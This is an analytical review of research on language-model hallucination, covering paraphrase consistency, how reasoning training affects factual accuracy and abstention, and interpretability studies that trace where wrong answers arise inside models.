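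*Same Question, Different Answers* is a better test of wording because it checked that its paraphrases kept the meaning, let models answer freely and used greedy decoding. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% right by majority vote across wordings. Yet on 29.7% of the questions, its answers did not all get the same grade.

Answers were graded correct, incorrect or not attempted, so grades could conflict without any answer being right. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 had conflicting grades on 47% of the SimpleQA questions, more than any other model, but its accuracy was only about 1%. Most of its conflicts were therefore probably between a wrong answer and an abstention, with rewording changing whether the model guessed.

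### A definition that excludes settled errors

*Hallucinations Live in Variance* measures how well a model's answers agree across paraphrases of each question, averages this over a set of questions, and calls the result semantic stability. It uses "hallucination" only for instability, so false answers that a model gives consistently across paraphrases cannot count against the claim in its title. Those answers must also be counted to determine whether hallucinations in the ordinary sense are mostly unstable.

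One of the paper's examples shows that its definition leaves out whether an answer is correct. The paper was written by employees of SparseTech, which is seeking a patent on a method of compressing models. They removed about a third of the parameters of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and trained the rest to imitate a more capable model. Agreement across paraphrases rose from 23.8% to 55.9%. Asked for the largest planet, the original model gave answers including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, none of them more than twice in ten tries. The compressed model answered "the sun" six times out of ten. On this question, the compressed model hallucinates less by the paper's definition, though most users would prefer the original, which sometimes gave the correct answer, Jupiter.

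The paper acknowledges that stable does not mean correct, and advises reporting accuracy alongside stability. In a test with 50 factual prompts, compression reduced stability from 0.44 to 0.23, which the paper attributes to the model settling on wrong answers. This explanation is hard to follow, because settling on any answer, right or wrong, should raise the stability score.

Some of the measured instability may come from differences in format rather than meaning. The formula counts answers as agreeing only if they are identical, and the paper notes that the original model varied in how it formatted its answers to arithmetic problems. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping answers by meaning.

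### Errors that no rewording repairs

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) count stable falsehoods as hallucinations and separate them from other wrong answers. They took trivia and other short factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked each one again in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings but no added hints.

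If any of these variants produced the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The term comes from psychology. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily say "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. If every variant produced a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues use that word for nearly the opposite, an error that changes from one attempt to the next. If no variant produced the right answer but the model expressed doubt at least once, the response falls into a third category, expressed uncertainty.

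The table shows how the missed questions divided when Kim and colleagues used ten paraphrases of each.

| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| The same three, plus one that invites "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

More than a third of the errors looked settled when the models had to answer, but few did once they could decline. This suggests that most of the errors that had looked settled were forced guesses about facts the models lacked, and that firmly held false beliefs were uncommon. It does not show that the models had become good at abstaining, since a single admission of doubt among all the variants moves a question into the last column. Inviting the models to decline also could not have reduced the share of semantic illusions, because a question with one right answer stays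 in that category however many admissions accompany it.

The split depends on how many paraphrases researchers try. Testing more of them can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation figure as an upper limit on how many facts a model cannot reach, though they found that the labels changed little beyond about ten paraphrases.

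Even when a question counted as a semantic illusion, the right answer was rare. Across 30 paraphrases, Gemma typically gave it about five times (17%) and Llama about four (13%). It is debatable whether a model that is wrong on 25 of 30 wordings knows the fact.

### When a lucky guess looks like knowledge

*Same Question, Different Answers* treats one correct answer among the paraphrases as a sign that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it unreliably. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) also studies questions that a model gets right in one wording and wrong in another, but it notes that it is hard to determine whether a model truly knows a fact, and treats inconsistency only as a practical signal.

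A simple calculation supports that caution. Suppose a model has narrowed the answer down to seven names and picks one at random each time the question is reworded. It will be right about 14% of the time, much like Gemma and Llama on their semantic illusions. The chance of at least one right answer in ten wordings is 1 − (6/7)^10, or 79%, and in thirty wordings it is 99%. Kim and colleagues would almost always call this a semantic illusion, though the model has only partial knowledge and may understand the question perfectly. Luck matters much less when there are many candidates. Ten random guesses at a birthday would include the right date less than 3% of the time.

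Even with greedy decoding, a guess made from ignorance can change with the wording of a question, even if the model interprets the question the same way. A model that lacks a fact may give several names almost the same probability, so a trivial change in word order can be enough to make a different name the most likely.

*Same Question, Different Answers* also had models paraphrase a question before answering it, to try to recover hidden knowledge. On a subset of SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Only about one in ten of the additional answers was right, which looks more like extra guessing than recovered knowledge. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 percentage points in right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones, so the method may have recovered some knowledge there.

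Luck probably doesn't explain all the semantic illusions either. Kim and colleagues tested seven existing methods that use a model's uncertainty to find and correct errors, giving them only the original question. The methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations. The 30% figure is roughly twice the typical rate at which a paraphrase produced the right answer, though the two are not strictly comparable.

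Stable errors are no easier to interpret than unstable ones, because a model can misread a question the same way every time. The examples below all come from Ganesh and colleagues' multiple-choice tests of Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Likely cause | Answer changed with the prompt | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The best medicine either depends on the condition or is laughter | Giving a mouse a cookie is a bad idea because it will ask for milk, as in a children's book |
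| Missing fact | A permanent tooth needs at least one, two, three or four lobes to form | Magnesium fights infection in oral polio vaccine (it is a stabiliser) |
| Learned falsehood | A hare is faster than a tortoise, or the reverse | Rosa Parks was the first to refuse to give up her bus seat (Claudette Colvin did so earlier) |

Ganesh and colleagues searched the web for likely sources of the stable errors, but the causes given for the changing errors are guesses based only on the answers. If the causes are right, the mouse is a better example for the upstream account than the tooth. Only the answer about the tooth changed, so anyone who simply counted changed answers would conclude the opposite.

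### Starting from facts the model knows

Researchers can rule out most guesses made from ignorance by first checking that a model knows the fact. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) did this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then looked for harmless changes to the prompt that made it answer wrongly. They compared these errors with errors on questions the model consistently got wrong.

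To check the division between known and unknown facts, they used steering, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers while it runs. Steering can bring out a fact the model has stored but can't supply one it never learned. It reduced errors on known facts by up to 22% and errors on unknown facts by less than 8%. This difference supports the division, although most of the errors on known facts remained.

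These errors match the upstream account most closely, since the model has the fact and the prompt determines whether the model states it. They still don't show that the model misread the question, because the prompt could have affected a later step instead. Some are also not passing guesses, since between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts came with high certainty and were more consistent across prompts than other hallucinations. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found errors of this kind with low semantic entropy, so a detector that relies on variation among answers would miss them too.

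It is less clear how often wording alone causes such failures in leading models. Calderon and colleagues tested models on Wikipedia facts, most of which the best models had stored. Changing only the wording of a question made no significant difference.

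## Does longer reasoning repair the failures or carry them forward?

A reasoning trace gives a model a chance to notice a mistake before it answers, but also more text in which to make one. The same model often answers somewhat more factual questions correctly with a trace than without one. But training a model to reason can also change how readily it guesses, and some models have become less reliable after this training.

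### Why o3 hallucinated more than o1

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, and reported that both hallucinated more than the earlier o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The system card published with the models gave an accuracy and a "hallucination rate" for each. Both figures seem to be shares of all the questions, so the hallucination rate would be the share answered incorrectly. The last two columns below are based on that reading.

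| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Neither | Hallucination rate, as AA-Omniscience defines it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | about 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | about 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

The newer o3 had more knowledge than o1 but declined to answer far less often. Its share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. OpenAI similarly explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more of both accurate and inaccurate ones. The smaller o4-mini also has less knowledge. All three models write a reasoning trace before answering, so the figures don't compare reasoning with answering directly.

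The trend was less consistent in later OpenAI models. In September 2025, alongside Kalai and colleagues' paper on why models hallucinate, OpenAI compared o4-mini with the small reasoning version of GPT-5 on SimpleQA. The newer model was right about as often (22% against 24%) but wrong much less often (26% against 75%), because it abstained on 52% of questions rather than 1%. The full-size GPT-5, however, still had a hallucination rate of 81% on AA-Omniscience at high effort. Models that reason at length therefore vary a great deal in how readily they guess.

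### Training to reason and reasoning for longer

While OpenAI reported a setback, DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 did better on SimpleQA than V3, which answers without a reasoning trace. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) investigates why results differ by comparing 12 reasoning models with versions that do not reason. It groups the models by how they were post-trained. Some developers first train a model on examples of long reasoning, then reward it for correct answers to problems that software can check. Others use only the examples, which usually come from a stronger model, or only the rewards.

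The table shows accuracy without and then with reasoning for half of the pairs. TriviaQA is an older and easier set of trivia questions.

| Reasoning model | Post-training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Examples, then rewards | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples, then rewards | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Rewards only | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
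| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Rewards only | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Examples only | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Examples only | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models with the full sequence improved on both tests. Most of the other eight got worse on at least one, some drastically. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence generally reduces hallucination and that either half alone increases it.

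That conclusion goes further than their data. They measured accuracy, which counts an abstention the same as a false answer. Some of the lost accuracy came from models that never finished answering. When asked what a character said in an episode of *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented line about living in fear until it ran out of space, and gave no final answer. This kind of repetition appeared in 15% to 18% of that model's wrong outputs, compared with about 6% for a model trained with the full sequence. The models also came from different developers who used different data, so the training sequence may not explain the difference. Li and Ng found that reward training often increases hallucination even when it follows training on examples, according to a summary of their work in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026).

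The Qwen3-32B comparison is the most useful here because the same parameters produced both results, with the trace on and off. Turning the trace on raised scores by 0.9 points on SimpleQA and 4.0 on TriviaQA. In Calderon and colleagues' tests on Wikipedia facts, traces similarly helped models recover many facts they had stored but could not recall directly. A plausible reason is that writing down related facts gives the model more cues. Asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, it might first recall that the winner was a Norwegian playwright, which could help it recall Jon Fosse's name.

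*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes further evidence from Gekhman and colleagues, who also found that extra computation at answer time improved a model's recall. But when a reasoning trace contained a wrong fact, the final answer was less likely to be right. The wrong fact may have misled the model later on, or hard questions may have caused both kinds of error. Their study could not separate these explanations because they only observed wrong facts in traces and did not insert them. The gains also do not keep growing. Hu and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which longer reasoning did not reliably improve factual accuracy.

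The effect of reasoning also depends on the form of the answer. R1 beat V3 on short questions, but Vectara, a company that checks summaries against their source documents, reported that R1 hallucinated more than V3 when summarizing. Yu and colleagues also cite a test of long answers in which R1 made more false claims than the models it was compared with. Longer or more detailed answers contain more claims that can be wrong, and accuracy tends to decline towards the end of long answers.

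Reasoning training can also make a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. Yao and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times, treated the share of answers that agreed with the most common one as the model's confidence, and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In Qwen3-14B, which was trained only on examples, the gap grew from 0.110 to 0.183 even though accuracy rose slightly. In a model trained with the full sequence, it shrank from 0.146 to 0.120. They say that the loss also shows up in the models' internal representations, but nine of the ten accuracies they report for that test exactly match the models' TriviaQA scores, so the table is probably mistaken.

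### Reasoning about questions that have no answer

A model that reasons well should notice when a question cannot be answered, such as a word problem with a necessary number missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 models and 20 sets of questions, including ones with false premises, missing details or answers that nobody knows. Reasoning training made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, and it made them worse even in maths and science, the subjects it focuses on. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones.

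The rewards used in training are a likely explanation. Training that rewards only correct answers favours guessing over abstaining, as do the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Training problems also nearly always have answers, so they do little to teach a model to question the problem itself. Yu and colleagues consider the evidence that rewards favour answering reasonably good, but note that nobody has yet isolated the effect by training copies of one model with only the rewards changed.

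This is some of the better evidence for the upstream account. A model that invents the missing number and then calculates correctly has failed before the calculation begins, and the training that improved its calculations did not prevent that. But the failure does not seem to be permanent. The small GPT-5 model abstained on half of the SimpleQA questions. In Fan and colleagues' tests, reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more often, but it did not have this effect on DeepSeek's models.

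### When the context is already false

Models increasingly work from text that other models have written, such as search summaries or notes from an earlier step. *PHRBENCH* (2026) tests what happens when that text contains a falsehood. It has 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. The researchers paired each question with one true piece of background and several false ones, none of which revealed the answer. They then sampled ten responses to each prompt from 18 models.

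False background lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points compared with true background. The next table gives some of the results, with the drop also shown as a share of the original accuracy. The last column covers responses that explicitly identified and corrected the false claim.

| Model | True background | False background | Drop in points | Share of accuracy lost | Corrected the claim |
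|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 16% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 44.5% | 38.0% | 6.5 | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 15% | 26% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 5% | 26% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 19% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.5% | 48.3% | 7.2 | 13% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 16.9 | 27% | 4% |

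The researchers call this a "strong-model trap" because stronger models lost more right answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models lost more mostly because they had more to lose, and each size lost about the same proportion. The evidence for a trap looks stronger in Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, where larger models lost a larger proportion, and in GPT-5.2, which fell from well above GPT-4o-mini to slightly below it.

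Part of the drop may come from losing true background rather than from being misled by false background. The researchers compared false background with true background, not with no background, so a model that makes good use of true information loses that help when a falsehood replaces it. The size of the drop also depended heavily on the kind of falsehood. Outdated scientific theories lowered accuracy by only about 2%. Misreported conditions of the problem lowered it the most, but in those cases it is less obvious that a model is at fault for believing the prompt.

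Larger models corrected false claims more often in all three families. This counts against the strict upstream account, which predicts that reasoning will justify a faulty starting point. However, the largest Qwen3 model corrected the claim in 39% of its responses but both corrected it and answered correctly in only 25%, so about a third of its corrections did not lead to a correct answer. In some failed responses, the model stated the correct principle but still based its answer on the false claim.

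These results involved almost no long reasoning. The responses averaged between 43 and 415 tokens, depending on the model, whereas a trace from a current reasoning model can run to thousands. GPT-5.2 corrected almost nothing, but its answers were only about 45 tokens long, which left little room for correction. More reasoning might have helped, since the largest Qwen3 model corrected the most and also wrote the longest responses. However, no single model was tested with both a short and a long token limit, so the benchmark can't confirm this. As with the planted answers in *The Last Word Often Wins*, a model may also catch a falsehood in the prompt more easily than its own misreading.

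### Misread the problem, or reasoned badly?

Two examples that Yu and colleagues discuss show how similar a misreading and a reasoning error can look. In one, a model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It understood the task but wrote that 1024 leaves a remainder of 29, when it leaves 1. It made three more errors of the same kind, multiplied the wrong numbers and answered 27 instead of 3. In the other, models had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points matched. Heyman and Zylberberg found that the models sometimes added connections that were not in the prompt, then reasoned coherently about the wrong network.

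Both errors carry forward, but only the invented connections fit the upstream account. To judge which kind is more common, someone has to sort a large number of errors. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUGUARD*, report such a split. On Natural, a collection of instruction-following tasks, they attribute 88.9% of 3,499 errors to logical missteps and 11.1% to factual inaccuracies. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, they attribute 98.1% of 1,985 errors to reasoning. (They count 1,946 reasoning errors and 19 factual ones, which leaves 20 unaccounted for, so the 19 may be a misprint for 39.)

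Taken at face value, these figures are strong evidence against the idea that most failures begin before reasoning, but Zeng and colleagues don't explain who or what labelled the errors, or by what rule. They also use only two categories, flawed knowledge from training and failures during answer generation. Neither clearly fits a misread question, so any misreadings among the 3,499 errors must have been counted under one or the other.

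In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, John saves $3 a day for four weeks and then buys a $12 toy, which leaves him with $72. The model turned "4 weeks" into "40 days", multiplied to get $120, subtracted the toy and answered $108. Every step after the misreading was valid. Their detector, which scores knowledge risk and reasoning risk as the text grows, registered a slight rise in knowledge risk at the misreading, but by the end it classed the risk as mainly reasoning. If the labels followed the same logic, the 88.9% could include many errors that supporters of the upstream account would say began before reasoning.

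The theory behind the detector has a related problem. It represents the correct answer as a list of numbers u*, the model's answer as u, and the average over many of the model's answers as E[u]. The total error then satisfies

‖u* − u‖ ≤ ‖u* − E[u]‖ + ‖u − E[u]‖

Zeng and colleagues call the first term on the right "data-driven" and the second "reasoning-driven". In effect, these are bias and variation, much like the two parts of error that Hägele and colleagues measured when they found that longer reasoning was associated with more incoherent mistakes. Despite their labels, Zeng's terms do not separate errors of knowledge from errors of logic. A model that gives a different date each time someone asks for Adam Kalai's birthday has a large second term, even though it lacks a fact and has done no reasoning. The first term is large when a model makes the same algebraic slip every time, even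 though its facts are correct.

The choice of tests also affects the share of factual errors. Maths problems need few facts beyond those in the question, and many of the tasks in Natural supply the text the model has to work on, so a low share is unsurprising on either. The split would probably look very different on PersonQA or SimpleQA, where nearly every question depends on a single fact. The figures still make it hard to argue that missing knowledge explains most errors on tasks like maths problems and those in Natural, but they don't show how many of the errors began with a misreading.

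### The comparison nobody has made

Yu and colleagues surveyed 312 papers and company reports, and checked in particular whether better reasoning comes at the expense of factual reliability. They set a strict standard. Researchers must change one specified thing, keep everything else the same, and measure reasoning and factual reliability separately on matched questions. If ΔR is the change in reasoning ability and ΔF the change in factual reliability, a study demonstrates the trade-off only if

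ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes that matter, chosen in advance. Suppose researchers give one copy of a model extra reasoning training and leave another copy alone, having decided that changes of 2 points or less don't matter. If the first copy then scores 10 points higher on maths and 5 points lower on factual questions, and the margins of error are small enough, they have shown that this training does harm.

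None of the 58 sources that Yu and colleagues reviewed on this question meets the standard, and none would even without the requirements for thresholds and margins of error. Yao and colleagues' comparisons fail because data, rewards and training methods changed together, and Gekhman and colleagues' fail because they did not manipulate the incorrect facts. A comparison of Qwen3 with its reasoning trace on and off comes closer because the parameters stayed the same, but the prompts and sampling differed. In that comparison, the trace improved overall accuracy but turned some right answers into wrong ones.

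The empty result does not rule out harm from reasoning, and Yu and colleagues say the question remains open. Because their standard covers only harm, the result also does not support the capability account's prediction that better reasoning brings reliability. They propose training several copies of one model from the same starting point, randomly assigning them different rewards while keeping the data and amount of training equal. Researchers would then count false answers, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions. This would separate the effect of learning to reason from the effect of learning that guessing is rewarded.

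## Where inside the model does a wrong answer begin?

Rewording a question can show whether a model's answer is stable, but not where in the model an error began. By examining the internal computations of models whose parameters they have, researchers have found that errors begin at several points. Sometimes the model never retrieves the fact, and sometimes the correct answer is detectable in the middle layers but the model outputs a wrong one. Estimates of how common each kind of error is vary widely, partly because researchers use different criteria to distinguish them.

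### From a name to an answer

Suppose the prompt is "Jon Fosse was born in the country of". The model receives the name in pieces called tokens, perhaps "Jon", "F" and "osse". In the lowest layers, attention combines these tokens, so the numbers at "osse" represent the whole name. The other main part of each layer, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), then adds facts that the model associates with the name, such as that Fosse is Norwegian and writes plays. In later layers, attention carries the requested fact to the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. The final step turns the numbers there into a probability for every possible next token.

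Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found this sequence in Google's Gemma 2 models, and earlier researchers had found it in others. The stages overlap, because each layer adds to a running total instead of replacing it. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, write this as

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

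where h_l is the list of numbers for one token after layer l, a_l is what attention added in that layer, and m_l is what the MLP added. They call the first part of the process, in which MLPs add facts about the name, enrichment. The later part, in which attention picks out the requested fact, is extraction.

Researchers can use the running total to inspect a half-finished answer. They take the numbers from a middle layer, apply the model's final step to them, and see which tokens score highest. This method, called the logit lens, is approximate, especially in early layers, where the numbers may not yet be in a form the final step can use.

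### Finding causes by copying states

The logit lens shows what an outsider can decode from a layer, but later layers may not use that information. Activation patching tests for causes by copying numbers from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model correctly names Michael Jordan's sport but gives the wrong sport for a player it doesn't recognise. A researcher runs both prompts, then runs the second again while replacing the numbers at one layer and token with those from the first. If the model now favours "basketball", the copied numbers carried information that it needed. A common score is

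recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The clean run is about Jordan, and the corrupted run is about the unknown player. If the clean run gives 6, the corrupted run −2 and the patched run 4, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. A recovery of 1 would mean that copying this one state restored the whole difference.

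Yu and colleagues adapted the method to questions that a model gets wrong. They added random noise to the numbers representing the subject until the model's output happened to favor the correct answer. Then they put back one state at a time from the original run to find which ones restored the error. When the model had retrieved too little about the subject, these states came mostly from MLPs in the lower layers. When it had retrieved the answer but not selected it, they came mostly from attention in the upper layers. A run that is correct only because of random noise is an odd baseline, but the result agrees with the same researchers' logit lens findings.

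Patching can show that a state carries an error without showing where the error arose, because the copied state also contains whatever earlier layers added. An answer may also not depend on any single layer. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) deleted layers one at a time from a model that answers questions about sound. In a test on a clip about the Kennedy assassination, no single deletion stopped the answer from appearing inside the model. Removing either of the first two layers stopped the model from recognising the event in the sound, and removing the last layer broke the output.

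### When a name brings up too little

A model learns a token's meaning by adjusting the numbers that represent it when it appears in training, so it learns little about tokens that rarely appear there. Most large models keep these numbers in two separate tables, one for reading tokens and one for writing them. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, point out that when developers add a new token, the model needs training data to connect the token's two entries.

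Familiar tokens can also form an unfamiliar name. In Ferrando and colleagues' tests, a signal active for unknown names was active for "Michael Joordan", which has an extra "o". Failing to recognize a name leads to a hallucination only if the model answers instead of abstaining.

Wang and Sun study the reversal curse, in which a model trained on the sentence "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't say who Mary Stone's husband is. The inference is trivial, so poor reasoning is an unlikely explanation. They suggest that the failure comes from two faults in how transformers represent concepts.

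Inconsistency can begin with how the model represents a name. When the model reads "Mary Stone", it forms a representation of her in its lower layers, but when it is about to write her name, it forms one in its upper layers. Nothing in the model's design ensures that the two match. The model may therefore be unable to use what it learned about her as an answer when she is the subject of a question.

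The other is entanglement, in which learning about one person disturbs what the model represents about another. Suppose α and β are the patterns of activity that two names produce just before the model forms representations a and b of the people. In a simplified model of one layer, a training step that is meant to change only a also changes b:

Δb = (α·β / ‖α‖²) × Δa

If both patterns have length 1 and their overlap, α·β, is 0.3, the second person's representation moves 30% as far as the first's. Names that share tokens tend to produce overlapping patterns.

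To test these ideas, Wang and Sun trained small transformers on invented facts. In one experiment, each person was a single symbol with its own numbers, so the model never had to assemble a name. The model learned to reverse facts it had seen in only one direction, with a mean reciprocal rank (1 if the correct answer always ranks first) between 0.81 and 0.98. In another experiment, each person had a two-token name, and ten people shared each token. Accuracy on reversed facts was 0.0%, regardless of the number of layers.

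They then redesigned the model to predict a person's internal representation instead of the tokens of their name. This let it reverse many facts, but deeper versions did worse. When 20 people shared each token, some deep versions' performance fell almost to zero. Widening the model from 768 to 1,280 numbers per token helped only a little. A memory layer that kept the concepts separate helped much more, with about the same number of parameters in that part of the model. This is some of the best evidence for the upstream account, because the fault lies in the representations and changing the design did more to fix it than making the model larger.

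However, leading models do much better than 0.0% on real facts, partly because ordinary text states many facts in both directions. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. A reasoning trace narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models did clearly worse in the reverse direction. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and fail only at recalling it.

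That conclusion may be too strong. A multiple-choice question supplies the candidates, so a model asked who first played at the Boardwalk club can check whether Oasis did, which is the direction in which it learned the fact. A reasoning trace could help in the same way by listing bands and checking each one. Neither result rules out Wang and Sun's explanation, but both suggest that a model can often work around the fault.

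### When a familiar name switches off the refusal

Before a model retrieves a fact, its middle layers contain a signal for whether it recognises the name. Ferrando and colleagues found this signal with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that expresses a layer's numbers as a combination of a few components out of thousands. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Two components distinguished these names in all four categories, one active almost only for known names and the other almost only for unknown ones.

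The researchers then changed the strength of these components while the model was running. When they strengthened the "unknown" component, the 2-billion-parameter chat model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also declined one about a famous player. When they strengthened the "known" component, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. Overall, though, strengthening the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly.

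Adjustments this large, about twice the size of the state itself, could produce effects that don't occur in normal use. But removing the model's ability to write the "unknown" signal also made refusals much rarer, which suggests that the model normally relies on that signal. The signal also affects recall by reducing later layers' attention to the name, so they extract less information about it.

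The researchers found these components using a model that had only been pre-trained, yet the components controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have connected refusal to a signal that already existed.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, appears to have a similar circuit. By default, it treats names as unfamiliar and questions as ones it can't answer, and signals for a familiar person or a known answer turn that default off. This can cause errors when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. In one case, the model was asked to name a paper by a researcher whose name was familiar. It couldn't name a real one, but the familiar name seems to have switched off the refusal, and it gave a false answer. The same mechanism could explain why Fan and colleagues found that models guess more about real but obscure subjects than about invented ones.

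In this case, the model may have interpreted both the question and the name correctly. It went wrong by treating familiarity with the person as evidence that it could recall a particular fact about them.

Models do have some information about the specific question. Ferrando and colleagues found another component, active just before the answer, whose activity differed between right and wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, this difference would correctly tell them apart about 73% of the time. The component was also active on ordinary text about unknown matters, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. *H-Neurons* (2025) used simple factual questions to identify neurons whose activity also predicted hallucinations in specialised fields and about things that don't exist. This suggests that different kinds of hallucination share some internal causes,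 although a neuron that predicts an error isn't necessarily where the error began.

### When the right answer is present but loses

A model can also come close to the correct answer and then give another. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, looked for such errors at the first token of the answer. They gave 500 factual questions to each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the answers were wrong. The researchers counted the correct token as readable if its best score in the middle and later layers was higher than those of other answers of the same kind. For a question about a country, the right country had to outscore other countries.

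With the logit lens, the correct answer was readable in 23% to 42% of errors, depending on the model. Two other methods, trained to decode the layers, gave 33% to 43% and 27% to 31%. A version trained on random labels still flagged 10% to 15%, so some of these detections were due to chance. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of errors. A substantial minority of errors therefore seem to occur after the right answer has begun to emerge, but it is hard to tell which ones.

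Ruscio and Thompson also adjusted the numbers at the final step to give the correct token as much support as it typically had when the model was right. This restored the correct first token in 83% to 92% of errors, while random changes of the same size almost never did. But the adjustment supplies the answer, so the high success rate is weak evidence about what caused the error. After the adjustment, the whole answer was correct in only 31% to 38% of cases, and errors with a readable answer were no easier to repair than the rest.

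Their comparison of prompt formats gives more evidence of where errors begin. For 18 to 45 questions per model, they found one format that produced the right answer and another that did not. The formats differed in details such as whether they used "Question" and "Answer" or "Q" and "A". They copied the numbers entering the late layers from the successful run into the failed one, which restored the correct first token 56% to 89% of the time. Copying from a run on a different question did so at most 12% of the time. The formats had therefore already produced an important difference before the late layers. Replacing only the outputs of the middle layers restored the token 39% to 74% of the time, and replacing only those of the early layers did so 21% to 45% of the time.

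These cases fit the upstream account well, since the fact is available and a harmless change to the prompt affects the representation that later layers receive. But they involved fewer than one in ten of the questions, and the experiment doesn't show that the model misunderstood the question in these cases. The format could have weakened the model's recall of the answer without changing how it interpreted the question.

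The study also shows that this kind of evidence can be fragile. An earlier version attributed the errors to the late layers, but it had added up the layers' contributions instead of rerunning the network after each change. Ruscio and Thompson replaced that conclusion and also found that their code had rescaled the final numbers twice. With that mistake, the reconstruction of one model's output matched the model's first choice only 16% of the time.

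Letter counting is a clearer example of a late failure. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that models that gave the wrong count still contained information about the correct one. Later layers then reduced the correct answer's probability, and the final layer's MLP alone removed about 7.5% of it. So the way "DEEPSEEK" is split into tokens may not fully explain why a model miscounts its Ds.

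The audio study found the opposite pattern. It took 73 clips for which the model could answer correctly from the sound, and tracked what happened when a text caption replaced the sound. The wrong concept typically took over at about the depth where correct answers first emerge, and the model did not revise it later. But a caption can omit audible details, so the model may have lacked the information it needed.

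### How many errors begin early?

Yu and colleagues made one of the first attempts to measure the shares, using fill-in-the-blank questions and three models that are now old. They counted an error as late (an extraction failure) if the true answer was among the top 1% of tokens in the output of at least one MLP. By this test, 78% of Llama 2's errors were late, compared with 70% of Pythia's and 33% of GPT-J's. Pythia and GPT-J were similar in size (about 6 to 7 billion parameters) and accuracy, so neither size nor accuracy explains the difference between them.

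The test is also lenient. For Llama 2, the top 1% was 320 tokens. There are only about 200 countries, so a model that had retrieved only "some country" could pass. Ruscio and Thompson's test requires the right country to rank above other countries, and it classifies far fewer errors as late. Their questions were also different, so the stricter test may not explain the whole gap.

Newer studies cover larger models, but they measure behaviour rather than internal states. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, only the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. All the questions had answers of at least two tokens. Supplying the first token corrected between a fifth and half of the errors. When the three weakest models are excluded, it corrected 40% to 50% at every size.

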